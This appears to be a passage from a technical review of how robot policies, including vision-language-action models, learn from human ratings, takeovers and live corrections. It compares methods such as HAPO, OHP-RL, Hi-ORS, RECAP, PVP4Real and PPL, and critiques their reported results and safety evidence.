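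Chen and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label, used them in three offline reinforcement learning algorithms and tested each policy in 500 runs. With CQL, the policy collided in 17.4% of runs with human labels and 4.6% with the program's labels. With IQL, the collision rates were 6.8% and 5.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. With TD3-BC, the rates were 7.0% and 7.4%, but the policy ran out of time in 30.8% of runs with human labels and 2.0% with the program's labels.

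The program had an advantage because its first rule concerned exactly what the test measured, and it received data on every collision from the simulator. The comparison provides little evidence about courtesy, which is harder to put into rules. It suggests that human judgement is most useful for problems that no sensor or simple rule can detect, such as glass walls. The only test outside simulation was a demonstration in which a small TurtleBot4 passed five pedestrians without a collision.

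### Ratings of replayed drives

Another option is to have people rate each behaviour as good or bad instead of comparing two. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, argue that comparisons are poorly suited to tasks that require precise behaviour, because the better of two bad options is still bad. In their method (FMR), a person watches a replay of a recorded drive and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The computer assigns each key press to the actions in a 600-millisecond window, to allow for reaction time. People can give a robot similar feedback live, but here they give it after the run is over.

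FMR adds a term to whatever imitation loss the engineers already use:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IL}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\log\tau(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IL}}$ is the imitation loss, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the feedback, and $\tau(s,a)$ depends on the rating of action $a$ in situation $s$. Without feedback, $\tau$ is 1 and its logarithm is zero. A single "bad" raises $\tau$ to 10 for the action the robot took, which adds about 2.3 times the policy's probability of that action to the loss. After a "good", every other action gets this penalty. The policy can therefore learn to avoid a recorded action without being shown the right alternative.

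The navigation test was a simulation in which the only moving agent had to reach a goal by a particular route, either diagonally through the centre or along two edges of the area. The simulation marked departures from that route with hazards that the agent could not perceive. The data consisted of up to 50 good human demonstrations of the route and 50 poor ones that never reached the goal, and a person rated only the poor ones. Poole and Lee measured misalignment as the share of steps the agent spent in a hazard.

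With ten good demonstrations and the strongest of the four imitation methods, FMR cut misalignment on the central route from 15.0% to 2.0% and raised success from 86% to 95%. On the edge route, misalignment fell from 23.7% to 9.7% and success rose from 59% to 71%. The paper reports reductions of up to 92% and 67% on the two routes, though the reductions calculated from its unrounded results are 89% and 69%. Its headline figure of 98% comes from a simulated swimming task in which a program supplied the feedback.

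FMR also did better than a method that learns from comparisons, which had a misalignment of 30.2% on the central route with the same data. This only partly supports the argument for ratings, because the comparisons came from adding up the ratings in each segment, not from people judging the pairs directly, and the two methods differ in other ways.

Negative ratings accounted for nearly all of the benefit in the navigation tasks. Poole and Lee suspect that they matter most when a drive starts to go wrong, which for a mobile robot might be when it fails to slow down for a doorway. When the ratings covered only a fifth of the poor drives, the method did barely better than imitation without feedback. It also helped less on the edge route, because few of the poor drives went that way and there was little relevant behaviour to correct with ratings.

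## Robot trials in which people take over

When a person takes over from the robot, the timing suggests that the robot's last few actions were going wrong, and the person's movements can show a better way to continue. A rating of a replayed drive can mark an action as bad without showing what the robot should have done instead. Takeovers also happen in situations that the robot reached under its current policy, which recorded drives such as those in SCAND don't contain.

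Most takeover trials with VLA models use robot arms at fixed workstations, where a bad mistake usually means a dropped or damaged object. These trials can show how well a policy learns from takeovers, but they provide much less evidence about whether a person can step in quickly enough to protect someone.

### What a takeover can teach

The most direct way to use a takeover is to train the policy to copy the person. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a supervisor watches the robot and takes over when it seems about to fail. Engineers then train the policy on the corrections with an ordinary imitation loss. This takes less effort than the original DAgger, in which an expert labels every situation the robot reaches, but the policy learns nothing from the robot's failed actions.

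When a person takes over from a robot, the robot's failed actions can serve as examples to avoid. A program can mark what the robot did just before the takeover as undesirable, or store the action the policy was about to take when the person overruled it.

Takeovers can also serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, as in RLIF, an earlier method that Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. A policy trained this way should learn to avoid situations in which people take over.

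All these uses assume that people step in for good reasons and at the right time. If a nervous supervisor takes over while the robot is doing well, a program that penalises the preceding actions will penalise good ones. If the supervisor reacts slowly, the mistake may fall outside the period the program labels.

### Action Preference Optimization

Xia and colleagues applied a preference loss to takeover data. Their method, Action Preference Optimization (HAPO in the paper's abbreviation), works in rounds:

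1. Engineers fine-tune OpenVLA on expert demonstrations of a task.
2. The robot attempts the task while a person watches, with a SpaceMouse (a knob for steering the arm in three dimensions) to hand.
3. When the robot gets into difficulty, the person takes over and corrects it.
4. A program labels the ten robot actions before the takeover as undesirable. It labels the rest of the run as desirable, including the person's corrections.
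5. Engineers train the model on these labels together with the demonstrations, and the updated model goes back to step 2.

The method trains on data from live operation using a loss related to DPO, so a preference method need not be offline. The weights change only between rounds, so the method belongs with the repeated batches in the opening section's table. The word "preference" applies only loosely, because nobody compares two behaviours and the program instead infers the person's judgement from the timing of the takeover.

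That inference is crude. The real demonstrations ran at 20 actions a second, so ten actions last half a second, slightly less than the 0.6 seconds Poole and Lee allowed for reaction time. If a person takes a full second to notice a bad grasp and reach for the controls, the grasp itself is still labeled "desirable".

DPO needs a good and a bad action for the same camera image. A robot that has knocked something over can't return to exactly the state it was in before, so Xia and colleagues chose a loss that needs only one labelled action at a time. It comes from KTO, a language-model method inspired by Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Training maximises the average of

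$$v(o,\hat a)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(r_\theta(o,\hat a)-z_0\big) & \text{if } \hat a \text{ is desirable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(z_0-r_\theta(o,\hat a)\big) & \text{if } \hat a \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

where $o$ is the observation, $\hat a$ is the action as a token and $r_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat a\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\hat a\mid o)}$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The reference model is the policy at the start of the round, $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the new policy has moved from it, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights. At the start of a round, both $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are zero, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 for every action. If training doubles the probability of a desirable action while $z_0$ stays near zero, $\sigma$ rises to 0.67. Halving the probability of an undesirable action has the same effect.

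The weights deal with a problem that chatbots don't have. Each of OpenVLA's action tokens stands for a bin. A prediction one bin away from the right one hardly changes the movement, but a loss on token probabilities doesn't distinguish it from a prediction at the other end of the range. Xia and colleagues therefore convert the predicted tokens back into a movement and measure its distance $l_i$ from the recorded one. They divide this by the total for the training batch to get a share $w_i$, and set

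$$\lambda_D=1-e^{-\beta_D w_i},\qquad \lambda_U=e^{-\beta_U w_i}$$

A desirable action gets more weight the further the model is from producing it, and an undesirable action gets more weight the closer the model is to repeating it. For example, if both constants $\beta$ are 5, desirable actions with shares of 0.30 and 0.05 get weights of 0.78 and 0.22, while undesirable actions with the same shares get 0.22 and 0.78.

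Xia and colleagues collected 50 runs with takeovers for each of four simulated tasks. They also collected 20 runs in simulated scenes with changed positions, backgrounds or textures, and 20 on a real arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick. They used the same data to test several other training methods.

| Training | Four simulated tasks | Altered simulated scenes | Original tasks, after training on altered scenes | Real task, familiar scene | Real task, altered scenes |
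|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 40.5% | 21.3% | 39.3% | 65% | 20% |
| DAgger | 39.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 65% | 15% |
| Sirius | 39.5% | 18.7% | 28.0% | – | – |
| DPO | 37.0% | 14.0% | 33.3% | – | – |
| TPO | 41.5% | 19.3% | 35.3% | 75% | 35% |
| KTO | 44.5% | 24.0% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Action Preference Optimization | 48.0% | 28.0% | 45.3% | 85% | 47% |

The two imitation methods, DAgger and Sirius, gained almost nothing from the takeovers. "DAgger" here means more behaviour cloning on the demonstrations and the takeover runs, and Sirius does the same with extra weight on the corrections. After training on the altered scenes, both also lost about nine points or more on the original tasks. Xia and colleagues credit the reference model with preventing such forgetting in the preference methods, but this explanation is incomplete because DPO and TPO also use a reference model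 and still lost four to six points.

The evidence for the reweighting is weak. KTO is nearly the same method without it, and its four simulated results average 44.5% (the paper reports 43.5%). The two methods tied on two of the tasks and were two points apart on a third. Nearly all of the advantage comes from a coffee task, where the reweighted method succeeded 60% of the time and KTO 48%. With 50 trials per task, chance could explain that difference. The poor result for DPO is little evidence of how it would perform on takeover data, because the researchers created its rejected actions by adding random noise to the policy's predictions instead of using real mistakes.

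On the real arm, success in the altered scenes rose from 12 of 60 trials to 28, a large gain from 20 runs and unlikely to be chance. TPO, the trajectory loss from GRAPE, reached 21 of 60, so the choice between the two preference losses may matter less than having the takeovers. When Xia and colleagues repeated the cycle after every 20 runs in simulation, success kept rising and the person had to control the robot for less of the time. But they didn't train a version on the same number of runs without takeovers, so the experiments compare ways of using takeover data and can't show how much the takeovers added.

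### A preferred and a rejected action at the same moment

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects pairs of actions for the same camera image by keeping the policy running while a person steers. At each moment of the takeover, the system stores the person's action $a_p$ as preferred and the policy's proposal $a_w$, which the robot doesn't carry out, as rejected. This assumes that every overruled proposal was worse than the person's action, though in a long takeover some of them may have been harmless.

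The policy learns by reinforcement learning while the robot works, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The preference pairs add a second term to its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta(s)\big(\lVert a-a_p\rVert-\lVert a-a_w\rVert\big)\Big]$$

Here $a$ is the action that the current policy would take in situation $s$, and $\beta(s)$ is a gate between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy wanted to move the gripper 4 cm sideways and the person kept it still. An action of 3 cm gives a value of $3-1=2$ inside the brackets, and an action of 0 cm gives $0-4=-4$. Moving 2 cm in the opposite direction also gives $2-6=-4$. The loss doesn't penalise the robot for going further from the rejected action than the person did, so the correction gives it a direction to move in as well as an action to copy.

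The gate limits this influence to situations where the person still knows better. Training moves $\beta(s)$ towards $\sigma(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,a))$ in situations where the person took over, and towards zero in those the policy handled alone. Here $Q$ is a network's estimate of future reward. The only reward is 1 for success, so the two $Q$ values can differ by at most about 1, ignoring the algorithm's bonus for random behaviour. This keeps the target for takeovers between about 0.27 and 0.73, and even a policy that matches the person still gets a target of 0.5.

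Mo and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm that had to press a bell from above, push a ball and move a sandbag. Their policy is a small vision network without language, so it isn't a VLA model. Among the methods compared, HIL-SERL adds the person's corrections to the reinforcement learning data, SILRI also pulls the policy towards imitating the person, and HACO learns from takeovers while ignoring the task reward. PVP uses the comparison between the person's and the robot's actions in the value estimates instead of the policy's loss.

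| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

These success rates were measured after training, with no human help. OHP-RL was clearly ahead only on the ball task. Three other methods did about as well with the bell, and SILRI was two points behind with the sandbag. The paper plots how the share of human control fell during training, but it gives no totals for takeovers or robot hours, so the saving in human effort is hard to judge.

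On the bell task, the robot succeeded only 34% of the time when trained on preferences without the reinforcement-learning term. A version with $\beta$ fixed at 0.5 reached 76%. When the gate could vary but its target in takeover situations was always 0.5, success was 100% again, but the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. The comparison of $Q$ values therefore seems to have made the robot faster, while the higher success rate probably came from letting the gate fall in situations the policy already handled.

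Another test is more relevant to robots near people. In the sandbag task, supervisors normally moved the arm to a good position for continuing. Mo and colleagues then had them move it only to a safe area. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. Someone who pulls a delivery robot away from a child will probably also just move it to safety. The result suggests that engineers shouldn't train the robot to copy such a correction exactly.

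### Keeping only the runs that succeed

Xia and colleagues tested their method only on models that output tokens, and they list this as a limit. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, avoid the action probabilities that make DPO and KTO hard to use with flow matching. Their method, Hi-ORS, keeps a run for training if it succeeded and discards it if it failed, whether or not a person took over along the way. The loss is

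$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[I(\tau)\,\big\lVert v_\theta(u,s_t,x^u)-(x^1-x^0)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $I(\tau)$ is 1 for a run that passed the filter and 0 otherwise. The rest is the ordinary flow-matching loss: $x^1$ is the recorded chunk of actions, $x^0$ is random noise, $x^u$ is a blend of the two in proportion $u$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns the direction that leads from noise to action. During a takeover, the system records more often than when the robot acts alone, so each second of correction yields more training examples.

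Lu and colleagues used Hi-ORS to fine-tune the VLA model π0 on three real tasks: raising a robot's arm to a target position, packing detergent from a conveyor belt into a box, and inserting a thin moisturiser pack into its base. Training updated the weights roughly every 1.5 seconds while the robots worked. The average success rate was 23.3 percentage points higher with Hi-ORS than with behaviour cloning, which corresponds to seven more successes in 30 trials, ten per task.

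On the insertion task, the policy reached 80% success after 1.5 hours of training. Each attempt took about 20 seconds, so at most about 270 attempts fit in that time. Lu and colleagues don't say how many included takeovers.

Without human correction, success on this task was 0%. This is the starkest result for takeovers in any of the ablations, but it partly reflects the method's design. Hi-ORS learns only from successful runs, so a policy that almost never succeeds alone has almost nothing to learn from. Takeovers supply the first successes, though extra demonstrations might have done the same. The system was also fragile to changes in how many actions the robot executed at a time, which cut success to 10% or 40%.

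Action Preference Optimization was designed to avoid another drawback of filtering whole runs. If the robot makes a mistake and the person rescues the run, the run counts as a success, and the policy trains on the mistake along with the rescue. This may do little harm in the insertion task. But if a mobile robot cut in front of a pedestrian before the supervisor steered it to its goal, the run would still pass the filter unless the definition of success included a measure of safety.

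### Larger deployments

Three developer reports describe people taking over from robots in more realistic work, such as restocking shelves and making coffee. The systems differ in how soon a correction can change the model's weights. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, presents a method called RECAP. The other two reports, *SOP* (2026), short for scalable online post-training, and *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describe systems from the robot maker AGIBOT.

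| System | Robots | When new weights reach the robots |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | 4 in the T-shirt trial | After a batch of several hundred runs and a retraining that averages 200 GPU-hours |
| SOP | 10 | After every 25 training steps. Robots load them within seconds to tens of seconds, between attempts |
| Learning while Deploying | 16 | At intervals during operation |

None of these arrangements lets a correction change the weights in time to affect the movement under way.

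#### RECAP

RECAP trains a value network to predict how many steps remain until the robot completes its task. The reward is −1 for each step and a large penalty for a failed run, so a value of −100 means that about 100 steps remain. The advantage has the same meaning as in PPO, and RECAP calculates it over the next $N$ steps:

$$A=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1}r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

If the value rises from −100 to −85 over ten steps, the advantage is $-10-85+100=5$, because the robot made fifteen steps' worth of progress in ten. If the robot instead crumples a folded shirt and the value drops to −110, the advantage is −20.

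Each action is labeled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. During training, this text label is part of the VLA model's input. When the robot works, the label is always positive. The model can therefore learn from poor actions without being prompted to produce them. The method also works with flow matching because it doesn't need action probabilities.

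Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value network estimates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt a task. They find corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it would not find alone.

Each of the two rounds of box assembly used 600 autonomous runs and 360 runs with takeovers. If every run lasted until the ten-minute limit, a round would take 160 hours of robot time, so a correction from the first day could take a long time to affect the policy. After the second round, the robots folded and labelled boxes with about 90% success in the allowed time. On the hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the same model fine-tuned on selected demonstrations.

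#### SOP

*SOP* is a system for moving data and model weights between a fleet of robots and a central computer. The learning method is interchangeable, and the tests used HG-DAgger and RECAP. Robots upload each attempt when it ends, and the learner mixes the new attempts with older demonstrations. The learner gives recent data a larger share on tasks where the policy's errors on that data are still high.

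Ten two-armed robots sharing one policy spent three hours restocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes. With HG-DAgger, the policy reached 94% success in restocking, 96% in folding and 98% in assembly. It did better than with RECAP, especially in restocking, where the variety of products made it hard to learn accurate values.

Plain imitation succeeded here, whereas the DAgger baseline of Xia and colleagues gained nothing from takeovers. This could be because SOP used a stronger base model, had far more data, and collected new corrections as the policy changed, while the DAgger baseline trained once on 50 runs per task. The smaller study therefore doesn't show that copying corrections fails for VLA models in general.

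Using more robots made learning faster, though less than proportionally. In restocking, one robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success and four took 72 minutes. Four robots were therefore 2.4 times as fast, although the paper calls the speedup near-linear, and they used 4.8 robot-hours in total instead of 2.9. After three hours, the success rate was 92.5% with four robots and 80.5% with one.

SOP's developers attribute much of the benefit to fast updates. Both learning methods did much better inside the system than in their usual batch form. But the researchers didn't vary only the delay, for example by updating the fleet every hour, so the results don't show how short the delay has to be. Very short delays also leave little time to test new weights before the robots use them.

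#### Learning while Deploying

HG-DAgger copies corrections, so it can't learn from a failed attempt that nobody corrected. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's own account, describes using reinforcement learning to learn from failures, partial progress and recoveries as well. Autonomous runs and takeovers go into a shared store. A central learner trains on this store and older data, then sends updated policies back to the fleet.

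The policy moves towards the target

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is a reference policy, $Q$ estimates future success and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the estimate counts. This has the same form as the optimal policy in the DPO derivation, with an estimate learned from outcomes in place of a reward learned from human comparisons. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and one action has a $Q$ value 0.2 higher than another, the target multiplies its odds by about 7.4.

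Wang and colleagues learn $Q$ by training a network to predict the full distribution of values, not just the average, so that many failures don't obscure the rare successes in a long task. This makes sense when a failed attempt only wastes time. Engineers training a robot to move among people would care more about the lowest values in the distribution.

The fleet of 16 robots worked on eight tasks, including restocking and three- to five-minute jobs such as brewing tea and mixing cocktails. Wang and colleagues report that one policy averaged 95% success after typically a few hours of real-world interaction, with the largest gains on the long jobs. That figure comes from training on autonomous runs and takeovers together, so we can't tell from it how much the corrections contributed.

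### Corrections or more experience?

A supervised robot collects new experience even when nobody takes over. If it improves after a day of takeovers, the cause may be the corrections, its own successes and failures, or simply more data.

In *SOP*, running the system improved restocking far more than adding human demonstrations did. For a model that had half the usual task data, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of operation with the system raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Those three hours could mean up to 12 robot-hours if all four robots in that experiment ran throughout, but the difference is still large, so having more data of the same kind isn't the main explanation here. The result supports the theoretical case for training on data from situations the policy itself gets into. How much the corrections contributed is unclear,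 because the robots collected them together with the rest of the new data.

Amin and colleagues tested corrections and autonomous runs separately on T-shirts and shorts. A RECAP model that learned from demonstrations and corrections, but not from autonomous runs, did worse than the full version. They also trained T-shirt policies on autonomous runs alone. After one round of 300 runs without takeovers, success on ordinary folding rose above 90%. In another trial, the shirts started in positions from which the earlier policy usually failed to leave the collar facing up. Two rounds of 600 autonomous runs raised success to 97%. People still judged each result, and Amin and colleagues report that the value of corrections compared with autonomous runs depends on the task. For box assembly, where more than a third of the runs included takeovers, they report no version trained without corrections.

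*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests autonomous practice on a larger scale, with up to 96 robots. The starting policy had already learned from demonstrations and HG-DAgger takeovers. After that, people only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. When an attempt failed, a program took up to three seconds of observations from just before the end and searched the fleet's successful runs for similar moments. The policy then trained more often on the actions from those moments. It never copied actions from failed runs.

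On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% (95 to 118 of 120 trials) on robots that had not supplied training data. So once a fleet's policy succeeds fairly often, it can make most of the final improvement without further corrections. This fits the Hi-ORS ablation, in which a policy without human help never began to improve. Corrections seem to matter most early on, when the robot can't yet produce the successes it needs to learn from.

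The same sequence would be harder to follow with a delivery robot on a pavement. In phone packaging, about one attempt in five failed at the start, and those failures determined what the program practised. Nobody could let a delivery robot collide that often, so a supervisor would have to prevent each collision. Engineers could perhaps use the moment of takeover in place of the moment of failure and search for similar situations that ended well. The robot would then need few corrective movements to copy, but someone would still have to watch it.

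## Live human feedback to robots on the move

The people around a mobile robot react to it, unlike the objects around a robot arm at a workstation, which stay still until something moves them. CHOP's annotators had to imagine people's reactions from a still image, but a person walking beside the robot can see them.

The acceptable distance also depends on context. Passing 40 centimetres from someone's shoulder may be normal in a crowded lobby but alarming in an empty corridor or next to someone on crutches. A collision cannot be undone, so it is the worst case for DAgger's bound.

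Some researchers nevertheless regard robot arms as the more demanding safety problem. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026), a survey of manipulation, rates types of robot work on five factors, including long tasks, physical contact and unsafe behaviour hidden by a successful result. It rates all five as central to manipulation but only long tasks as central to navigation, where it describes contact as typically absent. However, the five factors do not include bystanders, and a navigating robot can make contact with people or objects when something goes wrong.

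A person can help a moving robot by taking over, so that the policy learns from the takeover, or by correcting the current movement with an instruction, a key press or a sketch.

### Fifteen minutes in a corridor

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2 using only human takeovers. The policies began with random weights and received no reward for reaching a goal or penalty for a collision. The policy proposed a speed and a turning rate five times a second, and a person with a joystick either let the robot follow them or steered it themselves.

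The method, PVP4Real, turns each takeover into a target for a value network $Q$, which scores actions:

$$J^{Q}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|Q(s,a_h)-1|^2+|Q(s,a_n)+1|^2\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is a situation where the person took over, $a_h$ is the person's action and $a_n$ is the action the policy proposed. Minimising this moves the score of the person's action towards 1 and the score of the overruled action towards −1. A second rule applies to all the data, including periods without intervention. It sets each action's score slightly below the best score available in the next situation, which spreads the scores back to the moments before a takeover. The policy then learns to choose high-scoring actions and to copy the person's corrections.

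As printed, the second rule oddly lets an action that led the robot into trouble keep a high score, as long as there was a way out. This is because the best action available at the moment of a takeover is the person's own correction, which scores about 1. The method therefore seems to teach recovery more directly than avoidance.

The delivery robot used colour and depth images to learn to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, with obstacles and people in it. Training took 2,000 decisions, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computing time. For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained a policy by behaviour cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving. They then ran each policy 20 times on each test.

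| Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Drive along an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Pass a fixed obstacle | 50% | 85% |
| Pass a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for someone who suddenly appears, then resume | 60% | 100% |

The cloned policy tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall, and sometimes made unnecessary emergency stops. This is the compounding error predicted by the theory, and seven minutes of takeovers corrected much of it.

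A second task shows more clearly why it helps to collect data from the policy's own mistakes. The robot had to follow a person across an empty car park from about four metres away, using only the person's position in the camera image. In one test, the person set off at a right angle to the robot, which nobody had done during training. On the Go2, the cloned policy failed every time and PVP4Real succeeded every time. Ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of recovery because a human driver rarely loses sight of the person. A half-trained policy often does, and the supervisor then shows it how to recover.

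These results don't establish that the robot is safe. Even 20 successful emergency stops out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. PVP4Real also failed in two of the 20 attempts to pass a walking person, and Peng and colleagues don't say whether the robot collided or got stuck. They also don't count takeovers or collisions during training on the real robots. That is a significant omission, because an untrained policy was driving at people and a supervisor with a joystick had to keep them safe.

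### Learning from a collision that never happened

A supervisor who intervenes early makes it harder for the policy to learn how to act in dangerous situations. If the person takes over two seconds before a crash, the recording shows a human steering a robot that is still in a fairly safe position. The policy gets no example of what to do one second before a crash, though it may well reach that point when nobody is supervising it.

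Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predicted situations. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action, and a program predicts where the vehicle would be at each of the next ten steps (one second) if it kept repeating that action.
2. The screen shows the predicted path as a row of dots, and the person takes over if the path leads to a crash or off the road.
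3. The program pairs the person's action $a_h$, as preferred, with the policy's action $a_n$, as rejected. It attaches this pair to the current situation and to the first $L$ predicted ones.
4. The policy trains on these pairs and also copies the person's steering.

Action Preference Optimization looks backwards from a takeover and labels the robot's last ten actions as undesirable. PPL looks forwards, to the mistakes that the policy would have gone on to make. Its loss is

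$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid \tilde s)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_n\mid \tilde s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s)\big]$$

where $\tilde s$ is one of the situations with a preference pair and $s$ is one in which the person really steered. The first term is the DPO loss without a reference model, and the second is behaviour cloning.

The weak point is step 3, since nobody knows what the person would have done in a predicted situation. A gentle turn to the left may be right now and far too little half a second later. Cai and colleagues express this trade-off in a bound on how far the policy's expected return falls short of the human's:

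$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)=O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\mathrm{pref}}}+\delta_{\mathrm{dist}}\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error left over from training, $\delta_{\mathrm{pref}}$ measures how much the copied labels differ from what the person would have done, and $\delta_{\mathrm{dist}}$ measures how much the situations in the preference data differ from those the policy reaches on its own. A larger $L$ covers more of the policy's future and shrinks $\delta_{\mathrm{dist}}$, but it makes the copied labels less accurate. In the driving tests, $L=4$ (0.4 seconds of driving) worked best.

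The proof also assumes a fixed limit on how much any single action can change the expert's future return. That limit plays the same role as $u$ in DAgger's bound, so the guarantee, like DAgger's, is weakest for irreversible collisions.

The tests with a human supervisor used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic and obstacles. Each interactive method trained a driving policy for 10,000 steps, and the policy then drove without the supervisor on unfamiliar roads.

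| Method | Steps steered by the person | Success when driving alone |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| PVP (predecessor of PVP4Real) | 4,900 | 46% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |

PPL needed the least human steering and produced by far the best driver, after 12 minutes of training on a desktop computer. The human expert reached the destination 95% of the time. HACO and EIL used more than twice as much human steering as PPL but learned very little, so how the learner uses takeovers seems to matter more than how many it gets.

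Further tests replaced the human supervisor with a trained network. The full version of PPL succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% without the preference pairs and 4% without behaviour cloning. Copying the supervisor's action in the predicted situations, without using the rejected action, gave only 36%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from contrasting the two actions, perhaps because a preference for turning left over going straight stays correct for longer than an exact steering angle.

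The network that replaced the human took over whenever the predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow. This was possible because the simulator gave the program the position of every obstacle. The replacement weakens the case for a human supervisor where sensors can find the obstacles, but no similarly simple rule covers courtesy.

The human trials compared methods on success, return and how much of the route the car completed. None of these measures how many crashes happened while the person was supervising. Takeovers became rarer as PPL learned, but this could mean either a better policy or a less attentive supervisor.

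All of these experiments took place in simulation. The path predictor could not run the simulator ahead on a real vehicle, so Cai and colleagues also tried a simple model of the vehicle's motion that assumes everyone else stands still. The success rate fell only from 81% to 78%. This assumption is riskier around pedestrians, who can move more than a metre during the predicted second, possibly in response to the robot. The screen could therefore show a path as safe when someone is about to step into it.

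### From small networks to VLA models

Both studies train small networks, not VLA models. PVP4Real's corridor policy consists of a few convolutional layers that process tiny images from the past second. PPL's driving policy takes 259 numbers that describe the car and its surroundings, and no camera images. Neither policy takes instructions, and each learns a single task from scratch.

Action Preference Optimization used human takeovers to improve VLA models on robot arms, so the same approach may well work for VLA models that navigate. These models are less likely to learn as quickly as PVP4Real, which updates its weights on a laptop after every decision, because a model with billions of weights needs far more computation for each update. Even the SOP system, which its developers built for speed, delivers new weights to its robots only between attempts.

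Training on live corrections is also riskier for a pretrained VLA model than for a network that starts with random weights. A pretrained navigation model already drives reasonably well, and 15 minutes of corrections in one corridor could make it worse elsewhere. Like DPO, PPL is awkward to use with flow-matching models such as ABot-N0, because its loss needs the probability of each action.

### From an instruction to a limit on the controls

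Immediate correction avoids most of these problems, because it leaves the weights alone. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a system that takes an instruction such as "don't go under the standing desk" and enforces it in the robot's controller. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o translates the instruction into a short form with fixed fields: the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep, and the maximum speed and turning rate. If the instruction is ambiguous, the model asks the person what they meant.
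2. Two vision models find the object in the camera image. One recognises almost any object that a person can name but draws rough outlines, while the other draws accurate outlines without attaching the right names. The system keeps the accurate outlines that overlap enough with the rough ones.
3. A depth camera places the object in a three-dimensional map, which the system flattens into a floor plan. The object stays on the plan after it leaves the camera's view.
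4. The system turns the rule into a safety margin $l(x)$, which is positive when the robot's state $x$ obeys the rule. For a forbidden area, the margin is the distance to the area minus the required gap. For a speed limit, it is the unused part of the limit.
5. Before each command reaches the motors, a filter predicts what would follow from it and replaces it if the margin would become too small.

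For a vague instruction such as "be extra careful near stairs", the system uses the larger of two margins, one for distance and one for speed. The robot then counts as safe if it is either far from the stairs or slow enough.

The filter in step 5 computes a safety score for the robot's situation:

$$V=\max_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\ \min_{0\le k\le H}\ l(x_k)$$

Here $u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}$ is a sequence of controls and $x_k$ is the predicted state after $k$ steps. The inner minimum is the smallest margin during a manoeuvre, and the maximum is the largest of these values across all manoeuvres. If three manoeuvres have smallest margins of 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2 metres, the score is 0.4. The computer can't try every manoeuvre, so it samples 50 and refines the best one over two rounds.

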